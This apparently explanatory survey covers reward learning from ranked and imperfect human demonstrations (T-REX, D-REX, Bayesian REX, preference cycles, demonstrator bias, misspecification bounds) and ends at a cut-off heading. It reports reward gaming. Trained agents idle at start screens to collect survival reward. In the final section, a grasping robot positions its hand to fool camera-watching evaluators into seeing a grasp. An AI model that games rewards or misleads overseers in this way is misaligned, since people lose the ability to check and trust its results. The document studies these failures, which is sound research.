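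The researchers ran similar tests on three simulated robots that had to move forward as far as possible. A one-legged robot's nine worst attempts covered at most 3.7 units of distance. T-REX learned from them to cover 15.1, compared with 15.9 for a robot trained on the true reward. For a running robot, the best of the nine demonstrations covered 12.5 and T-REX covered 46.9, although 199 was possible. On the four-legged Ant, T-REX covered only 7.3 when the best demonstration covered 54.6, because the learned reward was only loosely related to distance.

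### Mistakes in the ranking

To find out how many ranking mistakes T-REX can tolerate, Brown and colleagues repeatedly swapped random neighbours in the ranking of the one-legged robot's nine demonstrations. They measured the error as the share of pairs in the wrong order, and ran the training nine times at each error level. Performance remained good until about 15% of pairs were wrong, which is five or six of the 36 pairs, and then declined gradually. These errors are mild, however, because the first demonstrations to change places are similar in quality, and misordering them does little harm.

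The crowd workers made many more mistakes. They saw two videos with a short description of the game's aim and chose the better performance or "Not Sure". The researchers took the most common of six answers for each pair and discarded pairs without a clear winner, which left 54 to 59 pairs per game. Between 12% and 41% of these pairs were ranked incorrectly, yet T-REX beat the best demonstration in five of the eight games.

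The accuracy of the crowd's rankings was a poor predictor of how well the resulting system played. In Beam Rider, rankings that were 63% accurate worked as well as a perfect ranking, but in Enduro, 59% accuracy produced a system that passed no cars. In Pong, 80% accuracy was not enough to keep the small gain from the true ranking.

Demonstrations can also be ranked without an evaluator's judgment. When the researchers ordered the robots' attempts by date, assuming that a learner improves with practice, results were comparable on most tasks. The running robot covered 51.4 instead of 46.9, and the one-legged robot 10.7 instead of 15.1. This method works only if the learner's later attempts really are better.

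### Rankings made by adding noise

Most collections of demonstrations come without a ranking or any record of improvement. D-REX, which Brown and colleagues introduced later in 2019, generates a ranking from unranked demonstrations. It first trains a system to copy the demonstrator, then has the copy play repeatedly while replacing a growing share of its actions with random ones. In the Atari games, the shares were 2, 25, 50, 75 and 100%, with 20 games at each level. D-REX labels every game with less randomness as better than every game with more, and passes these labels to T-REX.

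The human ranking thus gives way to an assumption that more noise always means worse play. The researchers support it with a simple model. Suppose there are n possible actions, only one of which is best, and the copy picks it with the same probability b in every situation. If a share x of actions is random, the probability of a wrong action is

(1 − b)(1 − x) + x(n − 1)/n

With ten actions and b = 0.6, this probability is 0.40 without noise, 0.65 when half the actions are random and 0.90 when all are. It rises with x only if b is greater than 1/n, meaning that the copy picks the best action more often than chance.

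A demonstrator can meet this condition on average and still violate it in particular situations. For example, a driver may be good overall but always brake too late at one bend. At that bend b is 0, so random actions would improve the driving. D-REX would still label late braking as the better behaviour, because it is more common in the drives with less noise. The method can tolerate errors that vary from moment to moment, but it treats a consistent error as part of the goal.

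The assumption also failed in more obvious ways. Copies of Breakout players sometimes got stuck because they did not launch a new ball, so a little noise helped them. Systems in several games learned to sit at the start screen, where the reward model gave them a small reward for every moment they stayed alive. Brown and colleagues solved this by adding four recordings of a player doing nothing and ranking them last. They acknowledge that this builds in knowledge about the task, and that doing nothing may be the best choice where the risks are extreme.

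D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of nine tasks, again counting the best of three runs. With the running robot, it improved on the demonstration by 418%. The exception was Pong, where the best demonstration won by 14 points and D-REX lost by 9.5.

In a control experiment on the Atari games, the researchers trained another system on a reward of 1 for every step it survived, with no information about the demonstrations. In Beam Rider it scored 5,584, far above the best demonstration's 2,216 and not far below D-REX's 7,220. It also beat the best demonstrations in Breakout and Q\*bert. In Enduro and Seaquest, where a player can survive by doing nothing, it scored 0 and 1, while D-REX scored 248 and 801. The results in those two games are therefore much better evidence that D-REX recovers what demonstrators were trying to do. The survival reward's success in Beam Rider may also explain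 why T-REX needed so little accuracy from the crowd in that game.

Later work has questioned the assumption about noise. *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression* (2020) objects that D-REX uses only the order of the noise levels, so it treats levels of 0, 1 and 100% the same as levels of 0, 50 and 100%, although play with 1% noise is nearly as good as play with none. According to *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations* (2023), the 2020 paper instead fits a four-parameter S-shaped curve to the relation between noise and performance. *Imitating the Imperfect* (2026) argues that performance may not fall steadily with noise in more complex tasks, and points out that D-REX treats all demonstrations as the work of equally skilled people.

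### When a system can beat its demonstrator

Brown and colleagues also prove a condition under which a system trained on a learned reward is certain to outperform the demonstrations:

best possible return − average return of the demonstrations > d + 2e / (1 − γ)

A return is the total discounted reward, γ is the discount factor, and e is the learned reward's largest error in any situation. d measures how far the trained system's behaviour is from optimal behaviour in the features the reward depends on. With γ = 0.99, an error of just 0.01 per situation adds 2 to the right-hand side, because the error can recur at every step.

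According to this condition, poor demonstrators are easier to beat because they leave more room for improvement. Extrapolation is risky because the condition also requires the error to be small in every situation, including those that no demonstration reached, where the reward model has no data.

### A range of rewards and a lower bound

Many reward functions reproduce the same ranking, but T-REX and D-REX each learn only one. *Safe Imitation Learning via Fast Bayesian Reward Inference from Preferences* (Brown, Coleman and colleagues, 2020) introduces Bayesian REX, which keeps a large sample of these functions. A network condenses each moment of a game into 64 numbers, and the reward is a weighted sum of them. A random search then samples sets of weights, with more samples from those that better predict the ranking under the Bradley-Terry formula. A laptop can generate 100,000 of these sets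 in about five minutes.

To evaluate a system, the researchers calculate its return under every sampled reward and sort the results. The fifth percentile serves as a lower bound, since the system's return is at least that high under 95% of the sampled rewards.

The average predicted return overrated a Beam Rider player that did nothing and survived until the emulator timed out, after nearly 100,000 steps. Its average was 102.5, compared with 57.6 for a player who actually scored 2,587 points. The lower bound ranked the two correctly, at −1,557 for the idle player and 31.5 for the scoring player, because some of the sampled rewards penalized idleness.

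One of the researchers also played Beam Rider in four ways. In one, which was deliberately terrible, the researcher sought out enemy bullets and never fired. In another, which was deceptive, the researcher moved and fired as though playing properly but tried not to hit anything.

| Style of play | Average predicted return | Lower bound | Real score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | 12.4 | 5.8 | 1,092 |
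| Bad | 10.7 | 4.5 | 396 |
| Deceptive | 8.4 | 2.4 | 176 |
| Deliberately terrible | 6.6 | 0.8 | 0 |

Both measures put the four in the right order, so the rewards evidently responded to hits and not just to busy play. But there was only one recording of each style, and all four lasted exactly 1,000 steps. In Space Invaders, differences in length affected the ranking. A player who hid behind a barrier and scored nothing had a lower bound of 39.0, while one who shot only some of the aliens scored 315 points but died sooner and had a lower bound of 25.9. When the researchers compared only the first 600 steps, the three highest-scoring styles took the top three places.

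The bound can also fail completely. In Seaquest, a player who did nothing had a lower bound of 842.5, while a player who scored 888 points had a lower bound of 25.3. Almost all the sampled rewards shared the same mistake, since nothing in the ranking contradicted it. Adding one recording of idle play, ranked last, lowered the idle player's bound to −578.

In Breakout, the bound for a system that scored 401 points was far too low, at −370, which put it below the idle player's bound of 1.0. None of the original demonstrations had scored more than 32, so the ranking contained no evidence that hitting the upper bricks was good. Adding two ranked recordings, one from this system and one from the idle player, corrected both bounds.

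A further test in Beam Rider compared the first 2,000 steps of two trained systems, one that had learned from a reward inferred by Bayesian REX and one that had learned from the real score. The system trained on the inferred reward had a higher lower bound on performance (38.1 against 19.5) but scored fewer points (649 against 2,135). A bound is least trustworthy for a system trained on a reward from the same sample, because training favors behavior that the reward scores too highly, and the other sampled rewards may score it too highly as well.

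Brown and colleagues state that the bounds are safe only if the features are good, the random search has covered the possibilities, and the preferences are accurate. If an evaluator consistently ranks by the wrong standard, nearly all the sampled rewards will reflect that standard, and the bound will be wrong despite its high stated confidence.

### Preferences that run in a circle

Answers to separate comparisons may be inconsistent, but a complete ranking can't be, because if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. The mildest formal requirement for consistency is weak stochastic transitivity, which means that if people choose A over B at least half the time, and B over C at least half the time, they also choose A over C at least half the time.

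The Bradley-Terry formula also requires the reward gap between demonstrations A and C to equal the gap between A and B plus the gap between B and C. If people choose A over B two-thirds of the time, and B over C equally often, the formula fits their choices only if they choose A over C 80% of the time.

A group of evaluators can choose A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two times in three, even if every evaluator is consistent. This happens, for example, when one of three evaluators ranks the options A, B, C from best to worst, another ranks them B, C, A, and the third ranks them C, A, B.

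If evaluators always prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, the Bradley-Terry fit gives all three options equal rewards, because it always reproduces each option's total number of wins. With 300 comparisons of each pair, every option wins 300 of its 600 comparisons, about as many as if evaluators had tossed a coin every time.

Leaving out one of the pairs makes matters worse. If nobody compares C with A, the remaining answers fit the formula perfectly. The model ranks A first and predicts that people would choose it over C 80% of the time, when they would really do so 33% of the time. If the missing comparison were between A and B, B would rank first, and if it were between B and C, C would. The learned goal therefore depends on which pair was left out, and the perfect fit doesn't show that anything is wrong.

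A circle in the data can arise by chance rather than from a real conflict. If people toss a coin for each of the three pairs among three demonstrations, the answers form a circle one time in four. It takes several answers per pair to tell chance from a stable pattern.

General-preference methods avoid the problem by giving up the single score. Their model takes two options and directly predicts how often people would choose one over the other. The only constraint is that the probabilities for A over B and B over A add to 1. Since there is no score to maximise, training searches for the solution of a game in which two players each choose a behaviour, and each player's payoff is the probability that people prefer their behaviour to the other player's. The solution, a Nash equilibrium, is a behaviour or a random mixture of behaviours such that people prefer no rival to it more than half the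 time. For language models, researchers call this approach Nash learning from human feedback.

If one option beats every other by a majority, the solution is to always choose that option. In the circle above, the solution is to choose A, B and C a third of the time each. Against A, this mixture wins with probability ⅓ × ½ + ⅓ × ⅓ + ⅓ × ⅔ = ½, and the same holds against B and C.

The two approaches can recommend different behaviour when a circle is uneven. Suppose A beats B 90% of the time, B beats C 60% of the time, and C beats A 60% of the time. With equal numbers of comparisons, Bradley-Terry ranks A first because it has the most wins. The equilibrium gives C a probability of two-thirds, and A and B one-sixth each. But if C beat A only 40% of the time, A would beat both rivals and the equilibrium would give it a probability of 1. The equilibrium can therefore depend on a narrow majority,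 which a few careless answers can reverse.

These methods no longer require evaluators to be transitive, but evaluators must still be attentive, and their choice between any two options must be stable. They may also have to answer more questions, because twelve demonstrations have 12 scores but 66 separate choice probabilities, and no formula links the unmeasured probabilities to the measured ones. The game doesn't correct systematic error either. If people prefer smooth movement to clean tables in every comparison, the robot that moves smoothly wins. A random mixture is also sometimes unacceptable, for example when each option would offend a different group of people.

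### What the ranking has to track

Even a perfectly consistent and correct ranking can teach the wrong goal. *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning* (2024) discusses CoinRun, a game in which the player must reach a coin that is always at the right-hand end. Ranking games by success therefore also ranks them by distance run to the right. Similarly, in several of the Atari results, ranking games by performance also largely ranks them by survival time, since good players usually last longer.

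Tien, He and colleagues showed in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) how serious this can be even without evaluator error. They generated behaviour of varying quality by adding noise to an expert system, as D-REX does to its copies, and labelled 52,326 pairs using the true reward. The reward model had access to all the information it needed.

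In one task, a robot arm had to feed a person with a spoon. The reward model ranked 97.6% of new pairs correctly, but a robot trained on it succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 99% for a robot trained on the true reward. In almost all the recordings, the spoon approached the mouth from the front. The model had learned to reward movement in that direction instead of closeness to the mouth, so it gave its highest rewards for moving the spoon past the mouth and behind the person's head. In another task, scratching an itch, the reward model's accuracy was 92.8%, but the robot trained on it succeeded 1% of the time, compared with 97% for training on the true reward.

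A model that makes this kind of mistake can still be highly accurate on pairs from the same source, because the two explanations agree on nearly all of those pairs. In a task where an arm reaches for a target, Tien and colleagues got much better results by removing the joints' angles and speeds from the model's input, which they could do because they knew that these had no bearing on the true reward.

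When nobody knows in advance which features are irrelevant, the researchers recommend wider coverage and new comparisons chosen to separate the possible explanations. The idle recording in Seaquest did this because it was the first long game that belonged last in the ranking. The equivalent in CoinRun would be to put the coin on the left and rank a player who fetches it above one who runs to the right.

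## Skill of demonstrators whose errors are unknown

Often a learner has only a record of what a person did, with no ranking to show which demonstrations were poor. Suppose someone steers a delivery robot the long way round a warehouse. They may dislike the short route or steer badly. The learner can't infer what the person wants without assuming something about how skilled they are and what kinds of mistakes they make.

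### Estimating skill and preferences together

Most IRL methods assume a highly skilled demonstrator. In *Joint Estimation of Expertise and Reward From Human Demonstrations*, Carreno-Medrano, Smith and Kulić (2020) tested how much harm it does to assume the wrong skill level. They define expertise as the ability to choose actions that serve one's own aims, so an expert and a novice can have the same aims.

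In their simulations, a person steers a robot across a grid to a target. The grid contains preferred roads, areas to avoid, slow zones and busy zones. Five weights, which always add up to 1, represent how much the person cares about a short path and about the rules for each kind of zone. The person follows the maximum causal entropy model, with a rationality parameter β between 0.1 for the worst novice and 100 for the best expert. (The paper uses the letter β for the inverse of this number, so there a high β means a novice.)

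The learner starts with 5 to 20 candidate sets of weights and six levels of skill. Each combination of weights and skill predicts how likely the person is to take each action. After every trip, the learner multiplies the probability of each combination by the probability of the person's actions under that combination, then rescales the results to add up to 1. This raises the probability of combinations that better predicted the person's actions and lowers the probability of the others.

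Carreno-Medrano and colleagues compared this joint estimate with a learner that assumed a fixed, incorrect skill level. That level always came from a different skill group, so the learner might treat an expert as a novice. Over 300 simulated cases with 20 trips each, the fixed-skill learner's regret was about 100 times as large as that of the joint estimate. Regret here is the average difference between a grid position's value under the true weights and its value under the inferred weights. The fixed-skill learner got the preferences badly wrong, but this regret does not directly measure how much worse a robot trained on them would perform.

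Conversely, a learner that assumed the wrong preferences and estimated only skill often misjudged the skill, because it counted actions that served the person's real aims as errors.

The joint estimate usually found the right skill group after about five trips, but it needed about 15 to estimate the preferences well. After 20 trips it still could not distinguish the two lowest levels of skill, since people at both levels act almost at random. Regret was about six times larger when the list of candidates did not include the person's true weights and skill.

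The researchers then applied the learner to recordings of six real people, each of whom had drawn up traffic rules for a simulated warehouse and steered a robot through it once. The learner concluded that two of them, whose paths were the longest of the six, cared mostly about a short path but steered poorly. One of the two never entered a restricted area, yet the learner's estimate of this person's preferences gave no weight to avoiding such areas. Nobody had recorded what these people wanted, so the researchers could not check these conclusions. A third person's recording could have come from a skilled driver who didn't care about using the roads or an unskilled one who didn't care about the restricted areas.

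### Demonstrators with a known bias

Even a low β, which means frequent mistakes, implies that serious mistakes are rarer than minor ones. Many human errors do not follow this pattern. People overvalue near-term rewards, overestimate their control over chance, and give losses more weight than equal gains. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) studied how such biases affect IRL in *Human irrationality*. They simulated all their demonstrators, because nobody knows a real person's reward function well enough to check an inference against it.

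They started from the Bellman equation, which defines the value V(s) of a situation s for someone who plans perfectly:

V(s) = maxₐ Σ P(s′ | s, a) × ( r(s, a, s′) + γ V(s′) )

P(s′ | s, a) is the probability that action a leads to situation s′, and the sum runs over every situation it might lead to. The person picks the action with the highest average of immediate reward plus discounted later value. Changing one part of the equation produces one kind of bias:

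- A short-sighted person uses too low a discount factor γ, or plans only a few steps ahead.
- A person with an illusion of control raises every probability to a power n and rescales the results. With n = 3, an 80% chance becomes 98%.
- An optimist gives extra probability to good outcomes, and a pessimist to bad ones.
- A loss-averse person gives penalties more weight than rewards of the same size.
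- A person who judges experiences by their peaks replaces the sum of rewards with something close to the highest single reward.

Chan and colleagues first gave the learner an exact description of the demonstrator's bias. They used 20 small random environments, each with 64 possible reward functions. After 30 actions, every kind of bias except loss aversion had some strength at which it led to better inference than perfect rationality did.

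This happens because a rational person often acts the same way whatever their preferences are. In one test, a driver had to merge between two slower cars, and the learner had to infer which of four weights the driver placed on speed. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead merged in much the same way under all four weights. The learner's average log-loss on the true weight was 1.383, almost the same as the 1.386 (ln 4) expected from a blind guess among four. Drivers who planned only three steps ahead swerved off the road to overtake if they cared enough about speed. For them, the learner's log-loss was 0.69, which corresponds to a probability of about 50% for the true weight instead of 25%.

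Random mistakes can help too, for the same reason as in comparisons: their frequency reveals how much better one option is than another.

The advantage disappears when the learner has the wrong model of the bias. Chan and colleagues repeated the inference with a learner that treated every demonstrator as Boltzmann-rational. This assumption hurt the inference far more than any of the biases had when the learner knew about them, and it could make the results worse than if the learner had ignored the demonstrations.

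Suppose a small reward is three steps away and a large one is eight steps away, and the person plans four steps ahead. They walk to the small reward every time, because their plans never reach the large one. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality can explain this only by inferring that the distant reward is not much larger than the near one. Every further demonstration raises the probability it assigns to this false conclusion, so it ends up assigning less probability to the truth than if it had ignored the demonstrations.

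The learner does not always need to know the exact bias. Knowing the type of bias was often enough to do much better than under the Boltzmann assumption, even when the learner had the strength wrong. Modeling a short planning horizon as a low discount factor also helped, as did the reverse. But avoiding damage is easier than extracting extra information, which requires a precise model of the person.

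Chan and colleagues suggest training people to act short-sightedly when they demonstrate a task, so that robots can learn more from them. The evidence is too weak to rely on this yet. The experiments included no real people, and a person pretending to be short-sighted may not do it in the way the learner assumes. In one of the driving tests, the search for the reward weights also started from their true values, which real learners don't have.

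### Why behaviour does not reveal skill

It is difficult for a learner to work out a person's biases from the same demonstrations as their preferences, as the example of the warehouse driver with two equally good explanations shows. Armstrong and Mindermann proved in 2018 that this difficulty is general. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) describes this work as a set of impossibility theorems about learning a reward function and a human model simultaneously from a single stream of data.

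The argument treats behaviour as the product of two things: a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which is the rule that turns wants into actions. The learner observes only the resulting behaviour, π. Many pairs of planner and reward produce the same π:

- The person is rational and has reward R.
- The person is anti-rational and has reward −R. They always choose the action with the worst consequences by their own standard, which is the best action according to R.
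- The person has no preferences at all and acts out of habit. The planner produces π whatever the reward is.
- The person wants only to do exactly what they are doing. The reward is 1 for each action that π takes and 0 for every other action.

A chess player who loses every game might be a weak player who wants to win or a strong player who wants to lose. Watching more games doesn't help, because both explanations predict the same moves. Assuming that the player makes random mistakes doesn't help either. A Boltzmann-rational person chooses an action with probability proportional to exp(βQ), which stays the same if both β and Q change sign. The difference matters greatly when a system that plans well adopts the goal it infers. If it inferred the reward −R from a rational person whose reward was R, it would do the opposite of what that person wanted.

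Scientists usually choose the simplest theory that fits the data, but simplicity barely distinguishes the rational explanation from the anti-rational one. A standard measure of a theory's simplicity is the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. A programmer can turn the rational explanation into the anti-rational one by adding two minus signs, so the two programs are almost equally long, however complicated the person's values are.

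It is even harder to exclude the explanations that the person acts from habit or wants to do exactly this. Any program for a planner and a reward that together produce π is also a description of π, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of π. The habit explanation adds only a few lines to that shortest description, so it is about as simple as an explanation can be. The true explanation is probably longer, because it must also specify which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Simplicity therefore does not separate R from −R, and it may favour an explanation in which the person wants nothing.

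One reply is that a learner can start with assumptions about people that don't come from the demonstrations. People rarely do the exact opposite of what would help them, and they generally want to be safe, fed and free of pain. Carreno-Medrano and colleagues made such assumptions when they allowed only positive values of β, which excludes anti-rational people, and considered only five features that a person might care about. They also had to require that the weights add up to 1, because behaviour alone can't separate the size of a reward from β.

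Skalse and Abate mention IRL methods that make more specific assumptions drawn from psychology, such as attitudes to risk or hyperbolic discounting, in which people discount steeply over the near future and much less over the distant future. Someone who sets an alarm for six every night and switches it off every morning seems to want two incompatible things. Under hyperbolic discounting, one reward function can explain both actions, because the extra sleep outweighs the benefits of getting up only when it is close. But if the assumption is wrong for this person, the learner will infer the wrong preferences, as the Boltzmann learner did for the short-sighted walker.

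Another approach is to learn the biases from data on many tasks. A person's goals differ from task to task, but their way of planning may stay the same. Shah and colleagues tried this in 2019, learning the human model and the reward in separate steps. Skalse and Abate report that Shah and colleagues concluded the approach has significant practical difficulties. Chan and colleagues report that it brought very little improvement over assuming Boltzmann rationality, and that Shah and colleagues attributed this to their neural network planner, which was less reliable than exact calculation.

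Even with better networks, the learner would need outside assumptions. A rational person and an anti-rational person with the opposite rewards act identically in every task. To tell them apart, the learner needs something like a few tasks where the person's goal is already known. For example, given that a chess player is trying to win a tournament, the learner can attribute losses to lack of skill, estimate the player's skill, and apply that estimate to games where the player's aim is unclear.

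### Errors in the human model that do no harm

No human model is ever completely accurate, so it matters which inaccuracies lead to the wrong reward. Skalse and Abate identified these for the three common human models in a 2023 paper. A person with true reward R* behaves according to g(R*), where g is the real relation between what they want and what they do. The learner assumes a different relation, f. With unlimited data, it learns a reward R′ for which f(R′) = g(R*), which would fully explain the behaviour if f were right. The model f is robust to g if R′ is always equivalent to R*.

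Skalse and Abate use two standards of equivalence. The weaker one requires R′ and R* to have the same optimal behaviour, and the stricter one requires them to rank all possible ways of behaving in the same order.

Two rewards provably meet the stricter standard only if some combination of three changes turns one into the other. The first is multiplying the reward by a positive number. The second is moving reward between the possible outcomes of an action without changing the action's average reward. The third is potential shaping, which adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to every step from s to s′, where Φ is any rule that assigns a number to each situation. These additions cancel out over a whole trajectory.

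| Assumed human model | Errors that leave the optimal behaviour unchanged | Errors that leave the whole order unchanged |
|---|---|---|
| Optimality | None | None |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong α, and some others that have no simple description | A wrong α only |
| Boltzmann rationality | Any, if the person sometimes takes every action and takes the best ones most often | A wrong β only |

The optimality model fails most easily because it doesn't allow for mistakes. If a person sometimes takes the second-best route, the learner has to treat both routes as optimal.

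The Boltzmann model requires much less of the demonstrator. Suppose three actions are worth 5, 3 and 0, and a person takes them 50%, 20% and 30% of the time. No value of β fits these figures, since the worst action is more common than the middle one. The learner will rank the worst action above the middle one, but it will still identify the best. That is enough for a system that can always take the best action, but if that action becomes unavailable, the system will choose the worst.

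Even the Boltzmann model fails when a person's most common action is the wrong one. The short-sighted walker always goes to the small reward and so does not meet the condition in the table. The theorem is therefore consistent with the damage that Chan and colleagues found.

Under the Boltzmann model, a wrong β is the only error that never changes the inferred ranking. Suppose a person chooses A over B 73% of the time. The log odds are about 1, and the model sets them equal to β times the difference in value. If the learner assumes β = 1, it infers a difference of 1. With β = 2 it infers 0.5, and with β = 0.1 it infers 10. A ranks above B in every case. A wrong β scales all the other differences by the same factor, so the order of the options stays the same.

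This seems to contradict the experiment by Carreno-Medrano and colleagues, in which a wrong β multiplied the regret by about 100. But the theorem assumes that some reward function reproduces the observed behaviour exactly. With a wrong β, that function is a scaled version of the true one, and the experiment ruled out scaled versions by requiring the weights to add up to 1. The choice of model doesn't explain the difference, because the simulated people followed the causal entropy model, which tolerates a wrong α, and β is 1/α.

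For example, a person with β = 5 might give roads a weight of 0.6 and short paths a weight of 0.4. They choose a road over nothing with log-odds of 5 × 0.6 = 3, a short path over nothing with log-odds of 2, and a road over a short path with log-odds of 1, or 73% of the time. A learner that wrongly assumes β = 1 but can use weights of any size will infer weights of 3 and 2. These have the right ratio, so the wrong β does no harm.

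Suppose the weights must add up to 1. If the learner assumes β = 1, no pair of weights fits all three choices. If it has seen each kind of choice equally often, the best fit is about 0.88 for roads and 0.12 for short paths, which greatly exaggerates the importance of roads. If it assumes β = 50, which treats the person as much more skilled than they are, the best fit is about 0.51 and 0.49, and it concludes that the person values the two almost equally.

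These errors change decisions. The person would rather have one unit of road than 1.2 units of short path, since 0.6 is more than 0.48, but a learner with weights of 0.51 and 0.49 would choose the short path. The experiment also gave the learner only 20 trips and a short list of candidate weights, while the theorem assumes unlimited data. A designer who isn't sure of a demonstrator's skill should either estimate it or let the size of the reward vary, because a wrong β does harm when both are fixed.

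With any of the three models, a learner can infer the wrong rewards if it uses the wrong discount factor or is wrong about what the person believes their actions will lead to. Suppose a person can have a reward of 1 now or a reward of 5 in ten steps. With a discount factor of 0.8, the later reward is worth about 0.54 to them now, and with β = 1 they take the immediate one 61% of the time. If the learner is given the correct immediate reward and β but uses a discount factor of 0.99, it infers that the later reward is about 0.59 instead of 5, and so ranks it below the immediate one.

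Skalse and Abate found this result surprising, because researchers usually choose the discount factor more or less arbitrarily. However, they note that an error in the discount factor can be harmless if only one step in the task carries any reward, because the discount factor then no longer affects which behaviour is best.

### How large the errors can become

The 2023 theorems classify an inferred reward only as equivalent to the true one or not, so a tiny error counts the same as a disastrous one. Skalse and Abate expected at the time that a slightly wrong discount factor would do only slight damage. In *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024), they measured the size of errors and concluded that a very mild mismatch between the human model and the person can lead to a very large error in the inferred reward.

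Their distance measure first removes from each reward function everything that doesn't affect how it ranks behaviours. It strips out potential shaping and shifts of reward between outcomes, then scales what remains to a length of 1. The error is half the distance between the two results. It is 0 if the two reward functions rank all behaviours in the same order and 1 if one ranking is the exact reverse of the other.

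Potential shaping can show how a small mistake becomes a large one. Suppose a reward function gives 990 points for entering a room with no way out and subtracts 10 points for every step after that. At a discount factor of 0.99, the later deductions add up to 990, so entering the room is worth nothing overall. A learner that assumes 0.99 cannot determine from any demonstration whether the true reward includes these points and deductions, because they would not affect the behaviour it expects.

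If the right discount factor is 0.98, the later charges add up to only 490, so entering the room is worth 500 points. A robot that uses the inferred reward with the right discount factor might go straight to the room. Multiplying the payments by 1,000 would also multiply the error by 1,000. But a learner that favors small rewards would never have included such payments, so the likelihood of the worst case depends on how the learner chooses among rewards that fit the data equally well.

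Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, had reached a more optimistic conclusion two years earlier. They quantified the error in the human model by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of how badly one set of probabilities predicts events that follow another. It is zero when the two agree.

They too began with a worst case. For any task with continuous actions, any human model and any finite set of demonstrations, they construct a demonstrator who differs arbitrarily little from the model in every situation, yet the inferred reward is wrong by more than half the largest squared distance between any two possible rewards. If the range of possible rewards is wide, the error can be arbitrarily large.

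Their simplest example has actions between 0 and 1. High actions are best when the unknown reward parameter θ is close to 1, and low actions are best when it is close to 0. The learner observes a single action, exactly 1, and infers that θ is close to 1. But θ is close to 0, and when θ is almost 0, this demonstrator is a billion times more likely than the model predicts to choose an action within a tiny interval around 1. Because the interval is so small, this difference hardly changes the demonstrator's probabilities overall, but the interval contains the only action the learner saw.

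Real people are unlikely to have quirks at exactly the points that end up in the data. Hong and colleagues therefore looked for a condition that excludes such cases, and chose strong log-concavity. Roughly, it requires that the logarithm of the probability of any action, plotted against the reward parameters, forms a single hill that curves downwards everywhere by at least an amount c. Under this condition they prove that

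average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2 / c) × D

where D is the average divergence between the demonstrator and the human model, calculated with the true reward and over the situations that the demonstrator visits. Halving the error in the human model halves the bound.

With plentiful data, the bound follows from the learner picking the parameters with the best fit. The true parameters can fit worse than these by at most D, since no parameters can predict the demonstrator better than the demonstrator's own probabilities do. Because the hill curves by at least c, if the true parameters are a distance d from the learner's, they fit worse by at least (c/2)d². So (c/2)d² can't exceed D.

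For example, suppose A is worth 1 more than B and a person chooses A over B 73% of the time, but the human model predicts 80%. The divergence D is about 0.014. The learner infers a difference of 0.72 instead of 1, so the squared error is about 0.08. The curvature c is about 0.31 in the relevant range, which gives a bound of 0.09 on the squared error.

Log-concavity can fail in ordinary tasks. Hong and colleagues describe a grid of nine squares in which going up is the best first move if the unknown reward is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. A person who goes up might have either a low or a high reward in mind, so the probability of that action has two peaks as a function of the reward. A small change in the human model can then move the best-fitting reward from one peak to the other.

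The bound can also be too loose to be useful. For short-sighted demonstrators, Hong and colleagues prove that D is at most

2 |A| R_max |γ₁ − γ₂| / ((1 − γ₁)(1 − γ₂))

where |A| is the number of actions, R_max is the largest reward, and γ₁ and γ₂ are the discount factors of the person and the model. With five actions, a largest reward of 3 and discount factors of 0.97 and 0.98, this comes to 500. In their own grid task the squared error can never be larger than 9, so the theorem would rule nothing out unless c were above 110. The argument for optimism about discount factors depends much more on their experiments than on this formula.

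The experiments began with three small grids. Each had a goal worth 3 points, a nearer stopping point worth 1, and lava to avoid. The robot moved in an unintended direction 30% of the time. The learner had to infer the value of the goal. Some simulated demonstrators underestimated the risk of slipping and headed for the goal when it was too dangerous. Others were short-sighted and settled for the nearer reward. The divergence from the human model and the error in the inferred reward both grew with the bias. The researchers found no case where a small divergence produced a large error.

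Results were similar in Lunar Lander, a game in which the player steers a spacecraft onto a landing pad. The unknown parameter was the pad's horizontal position. One group of demonstrators misjudged the power of the engines, and another had not finished learning to play.

The researchers also recorded ten people playing the game. Most did not allow properly for gravity and crashed before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a system to imitate all ten, used it as the demonstrator, and gave the learner a series of human models, from one that assumed near-perfect play to one that matched the imitation exactly. The closer the model came to the imitation, the more accurately the learner located the pad.

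This is encouraging evidence from real human mistakes, but the test was easy in that only one number was unknown. The setup specified that the players wanted to land on a pad, so the learner could not infer that they wanted to crash. Pooling the ten players also made them a single average demonstrator, whose errors may be less extreme than those of any one player.

The pessimistic and optimistic results are compatible because they start from different premises. Hong and colleagues assume that exactly one reward function fits the data best. Skalse and Abate object that this is false in most real cases, and their results cover every reward function that fits. The rewards for entering the room can do damage only because the data don't determine them, and they could not have arisen in Lunar Lander.

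Skalse and Abate also want a guarantee that holds for every reward the person might have, whereas the bound by Hong and colleagues concerns the one true reward and an average over the situations the demonstrator visits. The bound requires log-concavity, and Skalse and Abate criticise Hong and colleagues for leaving open whether this condition normally holds.

Finally, they disagree about what makes two rewards close. Hong and colleagues measure the distance between the parameters. By this measure, rewards of 0.01 and −0.01 for the same action are very close, although an agent would take the action under the first and avoid it under the second. Rewards of 1 and 100 are far apart, although the agent would take the action under both. Hong and colleagues acknowledge this weakness, but chose the measure because the learned reward may later be used in an unknown environment, where even a small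 difference between rewards can have large consequences.

For a designer, the most important of these differences is how much the learner has to find out. A better human model should steadily improve the result if people disagree only about where the landing pad is. But when the learner must work out what someone values from a wide range of possibilities, even a model that predicts their actions almost perfectly may lead to the wrong reward.

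## Evaluators who cannot see or check the result

Evaluators who pay attention and know exactly what they want can still reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see what happened. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), a post about the experiments by Christiano and colleagues, describes a simulated robot that had to grasp objects while evaluators watched through a camera. The robot learned to hold its hand between the camera and the object, which looked like a grasp.

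Even careful evaluators would have made this systematic error, because a hand around an object looked nearly the same as a hand in front of it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that evaluators could judge depth. This fix worked because someone had noticed the trick and knew what information was missing.

### Apparent and actual reward

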